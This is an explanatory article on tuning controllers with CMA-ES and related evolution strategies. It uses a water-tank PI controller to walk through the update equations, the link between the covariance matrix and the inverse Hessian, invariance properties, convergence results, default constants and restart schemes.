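# CMA-ES and other evolution strategies for tuning controllers: where they work well and why they are hard to use online

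## What does it mean to tune a controller, and what is an evolution strategy?

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a system into actions. A thermostat is a controller, and so is the program that decides when a traffic light changes. Most controllers contain numbers that somebody has to choose, and choosing them is called tuning. The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) can do this automatically. It tries a batch of settings, ranks them by result and moves its search towards the better ones. *The Modular CMA-ES* (de Nobel, Vermetten and colleagues, 2026) describes it as among the most widely used algorithms for problems where results can be measured but there is no formula for them.

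Machine-learning researchers usually say "policy" where control engineers say "controller". The two words are synonyms here, as they are in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026). Some policies are neural networks with thousands or millions of weights. Others are designed policies, in which people write the formula and leave only a few numbers to tune. According to Schoellig and colleagues, tuning a controller of fixed structure typically involves between a few and several tens of parameters.

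### A controller with two gains

Take a tank of water with an electric heater and a thermometer. The target is 50 °C, and the error e(t) is the target minus the temperature at time t. A proportional-integral (PI) controller, a very common design in industry, sets the heater power to

u(t) = Kₚ · e(t) + Kᵢ · ∫ e(s) ds,

where the integral runs from the start of the trial to time t. The first term responds to the present error. Alone it would leave the water slightly too cool, because the tank leaks heat and this term supplies power only while some error remains. The second term adds up past error and goes on raising the power until the gap closes. Either gain can be too large: a high Kᵢ makes the temperature overshoot, and if the thermometer lags behind the heater, the water may swing between too hot and too cold without settling.

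A controller's parameter vector θ is the list of n adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. For the tank, these are the two gains, so θ = (Kₚ, Kᵢ) and n = 2.

To find out how good a pair of gains is, someone has to run the tank. One complete trial, such as an hour that starts with water at 20 °C, is called an episode. Each episode produces a score called the cost, which tuning tries to minimize. For the tank, the cost might be the water's average distance from 50 °C plus a penalty for electricity use. Schoellig and colleagues use a similar cost for a cart that balances a pole, averaging ten times the tracking error plus the control effort over 30 seconds. The factor of ten is a human choice, and which parameters are best depends on it.

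The household draws hot water at irregular times, so the same gains will not produce the same cost twice. An evaluation is one measurement of the cost of one parameter vector, taken from a single episode or averaged over many.

### Tuning as black-box optimisation

What the owner of the tank cares about is the cost in the long run. Write c(θ, w) for the cost of one episode with parameters θ, where w stands for everything random in it: the draws of hot water, the starting temperature, the errors of the thermometer. The tuning problem is then to minimise the expected cost

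J(θ) = E[c(θ, w)].

Nobody can observe J directly, so Paulson, Sorourifar and Mesbah estimate it in *A Tutorial on Derivative-Free Policy Learning Methods for Interpretable Controller Representations* by averaging over N independent episodes. The estimate is correct in expectation, and its variance is that of a single episode divided by N, so halving the standard deviation takes four times as many episodes.

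A reliable comparison therefore takes many episodes. Suppose two pairs of gains have expected costs of 2.0 and 2.1, and the costs of single episodes are normally distributed around these values with a standard deviation of 0.5. A comparison based on one episode each will favor the worse pair about 44% of the time. With a hundred episodes each, the error rate falls to about 8%.

Black-box optimisation means minimising a cost that one can measure at chosen points, without a formula or gradient for it. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, defines search costs as the number of evaluations and holds that any measure of performance must account for both these costs and the value reached. The definition implicitly assumes that the search may evaluate any point, which is harmless in a simulation of the tank, but trying some pairs of gains on the real tank will scald somebody.

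A gradient, the list of slopes of J with respect to each parameter, would make the search much easier, since one could step downhill. Controller tuning often has to do without one because computing the slopes requires differentiating through the system's dynamics. As Paulson and colleagues point out, nobody can do that exactly without perfect knowledge of those dynamics. Even a perfect model may not help. If a robot's foot can either catch the edge of a step or clear it by a millimetre, the cost jumps from one outcome to the other with no usable slope in between. A controller that switches, such as a relay or a traffic signal, gives the same actions over a range of parameter values and then abruptly gives different ones. Delays spread the effect of an action over many later measurements, and computing a derivative means tracing the effect through all of them. Many simulators are also closed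 programs that return only a result.

A slope can be estimated by raising Kₚ by a small amount δ and measuring again. But if the results of single episodes have standard deviation s, the estimated slope has an error of about √2 · s/δ, so the small δ needed for a local slope makes the error large. A simulator can cancel much of the noise by replaying the same draws of hot water in both runs, which isn't possible in a real household.

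### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy does not need the slope of the cost function. It randomly varies the points found so far, keeps the best of the new ones and continues from there. Hansen and Ostermeier (2001) describe the family in similar terms in *Completely Derandomized Self-Adaptation in Evolution Strategies*. For the tank, one might start from a guess of Kₚ = 0.2 and Kᵢ = 0.0001, draw six pairs of gains at random around it, evaluate each pair, rank them by cost and take a weighted average of the best three as the new centre for the next cycle. Each cycle is called a generation, and the number of parameter vectors in it is the population size, λ, which is six here. If each evaluation averages ten episodes, it takes sixty episodes to move the centre once.

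CMA-ES draws samples from a normal distribution defined by a mean m (the centre), a step-size σ (the overall width) and a covariance matrix C (the shape). It adjusts all three as it runs.

The first evolution strategies ran on physical equipment. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel belonged to a group of students at the Technical University of Berlin who were looking for body shapes with low air resistance, which could not be calculated at the time. *Evolution strategies* (Beyer and Schwefel, 2002) dates the decisive experiment, on a jointed plate in a turbulent air flow, to June 1964. The procedure changed all the variables at once, mostly slightly and at random, and kept the new setting unless it was worse than the old one. On the plate, this worked better than adjusting one variable at a time or using a gradient-like strategy from numerical mathematics. Later the method produced a hot-water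 nozzle with such an odd shape that it took a while for anyone to understand why it worked so well.

As mainframe computers reached the universities, the group moved from equipment to simulation models, and the method changed too. Schwefel had already found in his 1965 diploma thesis that a search in discrete steps could get stuck at a position whose nearest neighbours were all worse, which suggested using continuous variables and normally distributed changes. In the 1970s he added versions that create λ new points before selecting any. One of these discards the parents even when they are better than all their offspring. Beyer and Schwefel recall that critics thought this perverse because the algorithm didn't use new information until the batch was complete and could lose a good solution it already had. Schwefel's reasons were that discarding the parents helps the strategy adapt its own step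 lengths, and that a parallel computer could evaluate a whole batch at once. Hardly any expert of the time, however, expected such machines on the market before the end of the century.

The standard CMA-ES tests controller gains in batches and selects new parents only from the latest batch. A cluster of computers can test a whole batch at once, so the critics' complaint that the method is slow matters much less there. A single tank in a house can test only one pair of gains at a time, so a batch of six pairs takes six trials in a row.

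The remaining problem was the shape of the random variation. With one width for all parameters, the samples form a round cloud, which suits the tank badly because the two gains in the starting guess differ by a factor of 2,000. Giving each parameter its own width stretches the cloud along the axes, but good gains may well lie along a slanting band, where a higher Kₚ permits a higher Kᵢ. To follow such a band, the cloud has to tilt. Describing a tilted ellipsoid in n dimensions takes (n² + n)/2 numbers, which is three for the tank and 210 for a controller with twenty parameters. Schwefel investigated this general kind of variation in 1975, but it was then largely neglected because computing power and theory were lacking and users preferred very small populations.

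Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier, also in Berlin, found a practical way to learn the shape from the steps that had succeeded. They presented it in *Adapting arbitrary normal mutation distributions in evolution strategies* (1996) and gave the full account five years later. In their simulations, the adaptation usually made an evolution strategy several orders of magnitude faster on test functions that were badly scaled and in which the best value of one parameter depended on the others. It brought no real advantage on perfectly scaled functions. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) calls CMA-ES the culmination of this line of work but criticizes the procedures of evolution strategies as still ad hoc. The name CMA-ES now covers a large family of algorithms, and the framework of de Nobel and colleagues can assemble more than 14 million variants from interchangeable parts.

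### Offline and online tuning

Offline tuning chooses the parameters in a simulator or on recorded data, before the controller runs the real system. Online tuning chooses them by trying them on the real system while it operates. In reinforcement learning, however, "online" often means only that the algorithm can query its environment, which may be a simulator. The 1964 plate falls somewhere between offline and online tuning because it was a physical object on a test rig. Trials took real time, but a bad shape harmed nobody.

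The two settings keep different accounts. Offline, a dreadful pair of gains costs some computing time and nothing more, and a search that passes through a thousand of them is a good search if it ends in the right place. Only the final controller matters, together with the question of whether the simulator resembles the real tank. Online, somebody lives with every trial. The usual measure is regret, the performance lost while searching compared with running the best parameters θ* throughout. Over T episodes it is

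R(T) = Σ [J(θₜ) − J(θ*)], summed over t = 1, …, T.

A hypothetical example shows how much offline and online comparisons of two methods can differ. The first method runs for 1,000 episodes at an average cost 3 units above the optimum, then finds the optimum exactly. The second runs for 50 episodes at 1 unit above the optimum, then settles on gains whose cost stays 0.1 units above it. Offline, the first method is better because it finds better gains. Online, over 5,000 episodes, the first has a regret of 3,000 and the second 545. Their regrets become equal only after nearly 30,000 episodes, which would take more than three years of uninterrupted running if each episode lasted an hour.

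Regret still understates the harm in safety-critical systems, where failures can injure people or cause serious damage, because a sum treats one disaster as equal to a long run of minor problems. Paulson and colleagues therefore make safety a separate condition: an episode must stay within its limits with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the accepted risk. One could instead give every unsafe episode an infinite cost. But an optimiser that uses only costs has to try a dangerous setting to find out that it is dangerous, so this approach, as they note, cannot guarantee safety during tuning.

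CMA-ES has competitors in both settings. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all past evaluations and uses it to choose the next parameter vector, balancing a low predicted cost against the information it could gain by testing where predictions are uncertain. In the pole-balancing example of Schoellig and colleagues, which had only one free gain, it came close to the best value after five iterations.

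Policy-gradient reinforcement learning varies the controller's actions at random, uses the recorded states, actions and rewards to estimate how the expected cost would change with each parameter, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that cost. It needs no model of the system, because the only derivatives in the estimate are those of the policy's action probabilities with respect to its parameters.

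In *Learning an Interpretable Traffic Signal Control Policy*, Ault, Hanna and Sharon (2019) designed a formula for controlling traffic lights and needed to know how well it could perform. They regard CMA-ES as a particularly effective way to tune continuous parameters, and since it also has few settings of its own and is fairly insensitive to them, they find it appealing for testing a designed policy offline. They think it may be unsuitable for online tuning, because a single update takes several full episodes and because the erratic exploration that helps the search escape local optima (settings better than all their neighbours but not the best overall) is a poor fit for a safety-critical system.

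## How does CMA-ES search for better parameters?

After each batch of trials, CMA-ES updates the mean m, the step-size σ and the covariance matrix C of its normal distribution. It does this using two vectors, called evolution paths, that record how the mean has moved over recent generations. The equations below follow the 2023 revision of Hansen's tutorial, and the numbers for the water tank use the tutorial's default settings for two parameters.

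Hansen advises rescaling parameters whose plausible ranges differ by several orders of magnitude. The tank's gains differ by a factor of 2,000, so we define x = (Kₚ/0.2, Kᵢ/0.0001). The starting guess becomes m = (1, 1), and a step of 0.1 in either coordinate changes the corresponding gain by 10% of its starting value.

### Sampling, ranking and moving the mean

A generation begins by drawing λ candidates:

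x_k = m + σ y_k, with y_k ~ N(0, C), for k = 1, …, λ.

To draw y_k, the program takes n independent standard normal numbers, scales each by the standard deviation along one principal axis of C, and rotates the result to line up with those axes. C starts as the identity matrix, so the first samples spread equally in all directions. Hansen's rule of thumb is to choose the initial σ so that the optimum should lie within 3σ of the mean in every coordinate. For the tank, σ = 0.3 covers gains from a tenth of the starting guess to almost twice that guess.

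Each candidate then runs the tank and receives a cost, and the program sorts the candidates from best to worst. From here on it uses only their order. Write y₍ᵢ₎ for the step that led to the i-th best candidate. The mean moves by a weighted average of the best μ steps:

⟨y⟩ = Σ w_i y₍ᵢ₎, summed over i = 1, …, μ

m ← m + σ⟨y⟩.

The weights are proportional to ln((λ + 1)/2) − ln i, rescaled so that the positive ones sum to one. With λ = 6, the best three candidates have weights of about 0.64, 0.28 and 0.08. The best candidate therefore has the most influence on the average but doesn't determine it alone, which gives some protection when that candidate scored best only because its hot-water draws were favorable.

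A number called the effective selection mass measures how much averaging this amounts to:

μ_eff = 1 / Σ w_i², summed over the positive weights.

Here μ_eff is about 2.03. Averaging the three steps with these unequal weights reduces random variation about as much as averaging two steps equally. The later updates use μ_eff to correct for this reduction.

### Controlling the step-size

If successive moves of the mean point the same way, the search could have covered the distance in fewer, longer steps. If they keep reversing, the steps are too long. CMA-ES detects both situations by adding up recent moves in the first evolution path:

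p_σ ← (1 − c_σ) p_σ + √(c_σ(2 − c_σ) μ_eff) · C^(−1/2) ⟨y⟩.

The factor 1 − c_σ makes old moves fade. C^(−1/2) undoes the stretching of the cloud, so that a move along its long axis doesn't count as long merely because the cloud is long there. The square root normalises the sum: if the ranking were random, p_σ would settle into a standard normal distribution, N(0, I). Its expected length is then known, about 1.25 for two parameters, and the step-size responds to the comparison:

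σ ← σ · exp[(c_σ/d_σ) · (‖p_σ‖ / E‖N(0, I)‖ − 1)].

CMA-ES widens the cloud when the path is longer than expected and narrows it when the path is shorter. When the path is about as long as expected, successive moves are roughly perpendicular. The damping parameter d_σ limits how fast the step size σ can change.

CMA-ES keeps a separate step-size even though C could describe the overall width as well as the shape. Hansen gives two reasons for this. The update of C can't closely match the best overall step length, and it changes that length too slowly. On a perfectly round bowl, the steps of a competitive strategy should shrink by a factor of about 1.28 for every n evaluations, but a reliable estimate of the shape needs data from a longer period.

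Hansen considers path length the best known measure for adjusting the step-size when more than one parent contributes, but it fails to find nearly optimal step-sizes on very noisy functions. This limitation matters for controllers, whose objective values often vary from one episode to the next.

### Reshaping the cloud

The second evolution path, p_c, is another fading sum of moves, this time without the correction for shape:

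p_c ← (1 − c_c) p_c + h_σ √(c_c(2 − c_c) μ_eff) · ⟨y⟩.

The switch h_σ is normally 1. It drops to 0 when p_σ is unusually long, which happens when the initial step-size was far too small. Then σ should grow, and the switch keeps C from stretching too fast in the meantime.

Then C changes:

C ← (1 − c₁ − c_μ Σ w_j) C + c₁ p_c p_cᵀ + c_μ Σ w_i° y₍ᵢ₎ y₍ᵢ₎ᵀ,

where both sums run over all λ candidates. (When h_σ is 0, the full equation adds a small correction to the first term.) The building block is the product y yᵀ, an n × n table containing every component of y multiplied by every other. Adding a little of it to C stretches the cloud along the line through y, so steps like y become more probable in the next generation.

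The last term, the rank-μ update, adds variance to C along the directions of the successful steps in the current batch. Since 2016, the default version has also given negative weights to the worse half of the batch, so C loses variance along the directions of those steps. The small circle on w_i° means that the negative terms are rescaled by the length of their steps, which keeps a very long bad step from making the variance in some direction negative.

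The middle term, the rank-one update, uses the path instead of individual steps. The path keeps the sign of each step, which y yᵀ discards because a step and its exact opposite give the same product. If the mean moves up the valley, back down and up again, the individual products are still large along the valley, but the moves mostly cancel in the path. Moves in the same direction add up, making the path longer than any single move. The rank-one update helps most when the population is small, because a small batch contains little information about shape.

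Even when the objective is a round bowl, estimating a moderately well-conditioned covariance matrix C from a single batch takes an effective selection mass of about 10n. For the tank, that is 20, roughly ten times what six candidates provide. CMA-ES therefore combines information from many small batches. With positive weights only, about 37% of the information in C is older than 1/c_μ generations. This is about 12 generations for two gains, and it grows roughly with the square of n.

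The steps y₍ᵢ₎ in these equations start at the old mean. Some related methods, including the cross-entropy method, measure how far the selected points scatter around their own new mean. On a slope, the selected points lie close together on the downhill side, so this scatter is small and the search distribution contracts when it should be moving downhill. When Hansen selects the best 50 of 150 samples on a linear function, the variance in the downhill direction grows geometrically if steps are measured from the old mean. Using the new mean makes it shrink geometrically, and the search can stop far from any optimum.

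### One generation for the water tank

The six candidates and their costs in this table are made up for illustration. The steps column gives y, so each candidate lies at (1, 1) + 0.3y in scaled units.

| Rank | Kₚ | Kᵢ | Step y | Cost | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.272 | 0.000127 | (1.2, 0.9) | 1.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.230 | 0.000130 | (0.5, 1.0) | 1.8 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.176 | 0.000082 | (−0.4, −0.6) | 2.0 | 0.08 |
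| 4 | 0.182 | 0.000112 | (−0.3, 0.4) | 2.2 | −0.29 |
| 5 | 0.248 | 0.000067 | (0.8, −1.1) | 2.9 | −0.76 |
| 6 | 0.122 | 0.000121 | (−1.3, 0.7) | 4.1 | −1.16 |

Both gains moved in the same direction in the three best candidates, up in two and down in one, but in opposite directions in the two worst. Candidate 5 responds strongly at first but closes the remaining gap slowly, and candidate 6 has too much integral action for its low Kₚ, so it overshoots.

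**The mean.** The weighted average of the best three steps is ⟨y⟩ = (0.875, 0.811). The new mean is (1, 1) + 0.3 · (0.875, 0.811) = (1.263, 1.243), which corresponds to gains of Kₚ ≈ 0.253 and Kᵢ ≈ 0.000124 that have not yet been tested on the tank.

The defaults give c_σ ≈ 0.446 and d_σ ≈ 1.446. Both paths start at zero, so p_σ is 1.186 · ⟨y⟩ = (1.04, 0.96), with a length of 1.42. This is 13% longer than the expected 1.25, so the step-size σ rises by 4%, from 0.300 to 0.312. In the second generation, σ would grow by a further 26% if the move had the same direction and length after correction for shape, or fall by 14% if it were equally long but exactly reversed.

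**The shape.** With c_c ≈ 0.625, the other path becomes p_c = (1.16, 1.07). The learning rates are c₁ ≈ 0.155 and c_μ ≈ 0.086, and the old matrix keeps a factor of 0.95. Adding the three terms, with unrounded weights and rates, gives

C ≈ [1.025, 0.433; 0.433, 1.035],

where the semicolon separates the two rows. The variances of the individual gains have barely changed from 1. What has appeared is the 0.43 off the diagonal: the next batch will tend to raise or lower both gains together, with a correlation of 0.42. The cloud's long axis now lies at almost exactly 45° in scaled units, and the cloud is 1.56 times as long as it is wide.

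Of that 0.43 tilt, the evolution path contributed 0.19, the three worst candidates 0.17 and the individual steps of the three best 0.07. Without the negative weights on the worst candidates, the cloud would be only 1.30 times as long as it is wide. Failed trials thus supply a good part of the information about shape, although they do not affect where the mean moves.

CMA-ES measures steps from the old mean. In the same example, the weighted variances of the three best steps are 1.00 for Kₚ and 0.83 for Kᵢ when measured from the old mean, but only 0.23 and 0.17 when measured from the new one. A method that used the smaller variances would sharply narrow its search after a generation in which the mean had made good progress.

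### Why the shape approaches the inverse Hessian

Near a smooth minimum, almost any cost function looks like a quadratic bowl:

J(x) ≈ J(x*) + ½ (x − x*)ᵀ H (x − x*).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how steeply the bowl curves in each direction. Suppose the scaled gains of the tank have a Hessian with 50.5 in both diagonal entries and −49.5 in the other two. From the optimum, raising Kₚ alone by 0.1 adds 0.25 to the cost, while raising both gains by 0.1 adds only 0.01. The bowl is a valley that runs in the direction where both gains rise equally. It curves a hundred times more strongly across the valley than along it, so its contour lines are ellipses ten times as long as they are wide.

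A round cloud searches such a valley badly. If the mean is on the valley floor at distance 1 from the optimum, a step can lower the cost by at most 0.5. With σ = 0.1, the sideways part of a random step raises the cost by 0.5 on average, which cancels the largest possible gain. The steps therefore have to be much smaller, which makes progress along the valley slow.

The inverse of H has 0.505 on the diagonal and 0.495 off it. A cloud with this covariance matrix is also ten times as long as it is wide, and it lies along the valley. In the coordinates u = H^(1/2) x, the cost function is ½‖u − u*‖² plus a constant, which is a round bowl, and samples drawn with C = H⁻¹ form a round cloud. *The Hessian Estimation Evolution Strategy* (2020) states that with this choice of C, every convex quadratic function becomes as easy to minimise as the round one. When two gains must change together, the search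 can take long steps along the combinations that work and short steps across them, and nobody has to know the right ratio in advance.

C comes to resemble H⁻¹ even though CMA-ES never computes a second derivative. While the cloud is rounder than the valley, candidates that stray sideways usually rank poorly. The selected steps therefore spread less across the valley than the sampled ones did, and the update reduces C's spread in that direction. This repeats until C is proportional to H⁻¹. The problem is then round in the coordinates u, so no direction has a lasting advantage and further updates make only random changes to the cloud's shape. C needs to match H⁻¹ only up to a constant factor because σ controls the cloud's overall size.

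Researchers have suspected this relation since the early days of evolution strategies, and several results support it for very large populations. *On the Covariance-Hessian Relation in Evolution Strategies* (2018) considers the single best candidate of each batch and proves that the covariance matrix of these candidates becomes proportional to the inverse Hessian as the population size goes to infinity. The result holds around any point of any quadratic bowl. The paper also cites earlier proofs by Akimoto and by Beyer for idealised algorithms related to CMA-ES, again in the limit of a large population.

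With a finite population, such as six candidates, the covariance matrix of CMA-ES keeps fluctuating around the inverse Hessian, according to *Convergence Analysis of the Hessian Estimation Evolution Strategy* (2020). This happens because the samples are random and the learning rate does not fall to zero. The variant analysed in that paper estimates curvature directly and does converge to the exact matrix. According to the same analysis, the difference has no practical importance, since a realistic cost function is hardly ever exactly quadratic.

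*Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy without a matrix* (2026) replaces the covariance matrix C with a store of past difference vectors and compares this method with ordinary CMA-ES, using 30 parameters. With a history window of 60, the spread of the generated points developed much as it does in ordinary CMA-ES. A window of 10 was too short to hold the shape of the distribution, so the points collapsed into a few directions and the search could no longer reach the optimum.

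When a controller switches abruptly, its cost may have no second derivatives, so there may be no Hessian to approximate. The update still works because it needs only ranked steps. Hansen states its aim more generally as approximating the contour lines of the cost function. An ellipse can fit a straight valley closely, but it can fit a curved one only a section at a time, so CMA-ES has to relearn the direction as it moves along the valley.

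### Changes that leave the search unaffected

CMA-ES uses only the ranks of the costs in its update, so any transformation that preserves their order leaves the search unchanged. Taking the logarithm of every cost in the table, squaring every cost, or replacing the worst cost of 4.1 with 4,100 would give the same mean, σ and C. This makes CMA-ES robust to badly scaled costs and to occasional absurd values from a simulator that breaks down. It also means that a trial that scalds somebody affects the next generation no more than any other trial ranked last of six.

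Methods that use the size of cost differences lack this property. *The Hessian Estimation Evolution Strategy* states that its own variant loses it because estimating curvature requires the actual cost values.

With noisy costs, the property applies to the number used for ranking, after any averaging. Suppose controller A has costs of 1 and 9 in two episodes and controller B has costs of 4 and 5. B has the lower average, 4.5 against 5. If the engineer takes the square root of each episode's cost before averaging, A averages 2.00 and B 2.12, so A ranks better. The property also doesn't cover changes to the cost function, such as doubling the penalty for electricity, which can reorder the candidates.

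A second group of invariances concerns the parameters. Shifting, rotating or uniformly rescaling the parameter space does not affect the search if the starting mean and step-size change accordingly. More generally, for any invertible matrix A, searches of f(x) and f(Ax) try statistically identical controllers if the second search's starting mean changes to match and its initial covariance matrix is A⁻¹(A⁻¹)ᵀ instead of the identity. For example, measuring time in minutes instead of seconds multiplies Kᵢ by 60, and tuning the sum and difference of the scaled gains rotates the axes. Neither change helps or hurts the search if the starting distribution is adjusted to match.

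Most users start with the identity matrix whatever their coordinates are, so runs in different coordinates do not have matching starts. Hansen notes that performance becomes uniform only after the algorithm has adapted its state. Until then, poorly chosen units make the search use more evaluations, which is why the tank's gains are rescaled at the start. The guarantee also covers only linear changes of coordinates. Many engineers describe a PI controller by Kₚ and an integral time Tᵢ = Kₚ/Kᵢ, and others tune the logarithms of the gains. Both changes are nonlinear, so the search may well run differently.

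Invariance also makes experiments more general, because a result on one test function carries over to all the functions that these transformations generate from it. A result on a quadratic valley, for example, also applies to the logarithm of that valley or a rotated copy of it.

### What is proved about convergence

In this field, linear convergence means that the distance to the optimum shrinks by a constant factor per generation on average, so its logarithm falls along a straight line. According to *Theory of Evolution Strategies*, methods based only on ranks can't do better than linear convergence; pure random search converges sublinearly, which is slower. CMA-ES has long converged linearly in experiments on suitable functions. Proofs came much later and are difficult because the mean, the step-size, the matrix and both paths all influence one another.

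The most productive approach looks at the algorithm through a moving magnifying glass. Let x* be the optimum and define

z_t = (m_t − x*)/σ_t,

the distance to the optimum measured in current step-sizes. Both m_t − x* and σ_t should shrink towards zero, but their ratio can settle into a stable random pattern. If it does, then the distance and the step-size change at the same long-run rate, namely the average change in log σ per generation. A law of large numbers turns that average into a rate of convergence, provided that it is negative.

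The argument requires z_t to be a Markov chain, meaning that its next value depends only on its current value and new random numbers. This holds when the cost function is scaling-invariant, so that scaling two points' distances from the optimum by the same factor, such as one half, doesn't change which point ranks ahead. Quadratic bowls and their order-preserving transformations are scaling-invariant, but functions with several separate local minima are not.

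*Global linear convergence of Evolution Strategies with recombination on scaling-invariant functions* (2021) used this approach to prove linear convergence for strategies that adapt σ but keep the cloud round. Adapting the covariance matrix as well makes the chain considerably more complicated, because its state then includes a normalised covariance matrix and both evolution paths. *Irreducibility of nonsmooth state-space models with an application to CMA-ES* (2024) addressed part of this problem by studying whether the chain can reach all relevant regions of its state space and avoids fixed cycles. If the chain is also stable, meaning it keeps returning to a typical range of states, and certain averages are finite, the distance to the optimum changes linearly in the long run. The paper presents its result as a step towards proving linear convergence.

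That proof now exists for one class of functions. According to *Linear convergence of evolution strategies to local minima* (Gissler, 2026), work from 2024 proved that CMA-ES itself converges linearly on ellipsoidal functions, whose contours are ellipses or their higher-dimensional counterparts. This covers the valley of the two gains, at least if the valley is exactly quadratic and the cost has no noise.

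Gissler's own theorem goes beyond scaling-invariant functions, but only for a simpler algorithm with a round cloud, no covariance adaptation and no evolution path for the step-size. The function must be smooth near a local minimum and curve upwards there in every direction. For any ε chosen beforehand, a search that starts close enough to this minimum with a small enough σ converges linearly to it with probability at least 1 − ε. It converges at the same rate as on the function's quadratic approximation at the minimum. The theorem sets no conditions on the function elsewhere, so there may be better minima.

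As σ shrinks, the strategy samples from a smaller region around the minimum, where the function is approximately quadratic. Gissler runs the real process and the idealised quadratic one on the same random numbers and shows that, with high probability, they coincide at every iteration. This can't be guaranteed, because a normal distribution always has some chance of moving the search out of the neighbourhood. The probability that the two processes differ falls as a power of the initial step-size.

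Gissler illustrates this on the ten-dimensional Rastrigin function, a bowl covered with a regular pattern of dips. Twenty runs started at a distance of 0.05 from the global minimum and twenty at the same distance from a worse local minimum, all with σ = 0.01. In both cases the search converged at the predicted rate to the minimum it had started beside. Linear convergence describes how quickly the search approaches a minimum and doesn't guarantee that the minimum is a good one. When tuning a controller, a search that starts near a mediocre design with a small initial step-size is therefore very likely to end there.

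The theorem also requires a small learning rate for the mean and strong damping of σ. The illustration uses a learning rate of 0.2 and a damping of 50, while Hansen's defaults for CMA-ES are 1 and roughly 1. Gissler expects convergence with default settings too, based on numerical evidence, and leaves the extension to covariance adaptation for future work. The existing proofs therefore cover full CMA-ES on ellipsoidal functions and, locally, a simpler strategy on general smooth functions. For CMA-ES on functions with several minima, the evidence is still experimental. The claim that the inverse Hessian is the best possible covariance matrix on a quadratic bowl also rests on experimental evidence. Hansen calls the intuition good and the evidence strong, but notes that a rigorous proof is missing.

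All these theorems assume that a parameter vector has one fixed cost, but in the tank example, the cost also depends on when people draw hot water. Far from the optimum this may matter little, since the differences between candidates are larger than the noise. As the cloud contracts, the true differences shrink while the noise stays the same, and eventually the ranking is nearly random. Hansen designed the updates so that under a purely random ranking the expected values of m, C and log σ stay the same, so the search does not drift systematically toward the optimum or away from it. The mean wanders around the optimum at a distance that depends on the noise, and getting closer requires averaging more episodes in each evaluation.

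## Why does CMA-ES need so few settings?

Ault and colleagues liked CMA-ES because it has few settings of its own and its results depend little on them. These are separate properties, since an algorithm with only one setting could still fail if someone chose it badly.

### Constants that the program computes

In the water-tank example, the updates used recombination weights, two fading rates, a damping parameter and two learning rates. The tank's owner chose none of these, because the program computes them all from the number of parameters n and the population size λ. The default for λ depends only on n. The formulas below are the defaults in Hansen's tutorial.

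| Constant | Role | Default | n = 2 | n = 10 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | candidates per generation | 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋ | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| μ | candidates that move the mean | ⌊λ/2⌋ | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| c_σ | fading rate of the step-size path | (μ_eff + 2)/(n + μ_eff + 5) | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| d_σ | damping of the step-size | 1 + c_σ + 2 max(0, √((μ_eff − 1)/(n + 1)) − 1) | 1.45 | 1.28 | 1.20 |
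| c_c | fading rate of the shape path | (4 + μ_eff/n)/(n + 4 + 2μ_eff/n) | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| c₁ | weight of the path in C | 2/((n + 1.3)² + μ_eff) | 0.155 | 0.015 | 0.004 |
| c_μ | weight of the latest batch in C | min(1 − c₁, 2(μ_eff + 1/μ_eff − 1.75)/((n + 2)² + μ_eff)) | 0.086 | 0.024 | 0.009 |

The two learning rates for C fall roughly with the square of n. Going from two parameters to twenty gives the matrix far more entries to learn but only doubles the number of candidates per generation, so each generation is allowed to change the matrix only a little. The step-size is a single number and can adapt much faster. The population grows slowly with n, reaching only 17 candidates for a hundred parameters.

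Nothing in these formulas refers to the controller or the units of its cost. Invariance makes this possible, because constants that suit one test function also suit its rescaled and rotated copies. In plain gradient descent, by contrast, doubling the cost doubles every step, so the user has to halve the learning rate to compensate. Hansen and others still had to find good values for the constants, which they did through analysis and experiments on test functions.

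Hansen advises against changing the defaults, except that users can raise the population size λ and might lower the learning rates for C on noisy functions. A larger population makes the search more robust and better at finding good regions, but doubling it can require up to twice as many evaluations. Hansen warns that a population smaller than the default can badly harm performance.

The first exception can matter a great deal. *Refined CMA-ES for CEC 2026 Bound-Constrained Single-Objective Optimization* (2026) raised λ from 14 to 120 for a contest with 30 parameters, adjusted the initial step-size and made two changes to the algorithm. The result was significantly better than default CMA-ES on 23 of 29 functions and worse on one. Nearly all of the gain came from the changes to λ and the initial step-size. The full version beat the default by 28,308 ranking points, while the algorithmic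 changes alone gained 1,615.

### Choices without a formula

The user has to choose a starting point and an initial step-size, σ. If the best value of a parameter probably lies between a and b, Hansen suggests starting at a random point in that interval with σ = 0.3(b − a). This roughly follows the 3σ rule of thumb even if the start and the optimum lie at opposite ends of the interval.

A default initial step-size is hard to interpret without knowing how the parameters are scaled. The framework of de Nobel and colleagues uses 2.0, while *ShapeBench* (2026), a benchmark for aerodynamic design, uses 0.3 with every parameter rescaled to between 0 and 1. CMA-ES adapts the step-size as it runs, so a poor initial value often does limited damage. *Improving through Interaction* (2026), which used CMA-ES to generate queries for users, varied the initial value from 0.01 to 1.5 and found that it had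 little effect on the results. The choice may matter more when the cost function has many local minima, because a small initial step-size can trap the search in one of them.

Bounds need a rule for candidates that fall outside them, such as a negative gain. Drawing again until the candidate is valid works if the optimum lies well inside the permitted region, but de Nobel and colleagues warn that the search can stall when the mean is close to a bound. Moving the candidate to the nearest valid point and updating as usual is risky too, because the updates assume normally distributed samples, and the step-size may then diverge or shrink too fast. Hansen's alternative is to measure the cost at the nearest valid point and add a penalty proportional to the squared distance from it:

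penalised cost = J(x_valid) + α‖x − x_valid‖².

The user then has to choose α so that the penalties and the ordinary cost differences have similar magnitudes.

Restarts guard against ending in a poor local minimum. A run normally stops when the cloud has become tiny, when the best costs of recent generations barely differ, or when the best and median costs have stopped improving. A scheme called IPOP (increasing population) then starts again with twice as many candidates, so the tank's search would use 6, then 12, then 24. Small populations converge quickly on easy problems, and the scheme uses larger ones only after smaller ones have failed.

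BIPOP (bi-population) alternates this series with a second series of smaller runs. Each smaller run has a random population size between the original and half the current large one, and an initial step-size up to a hundred times smaller than the original. The next run comes from whichever series has used fewer evaluations so far.

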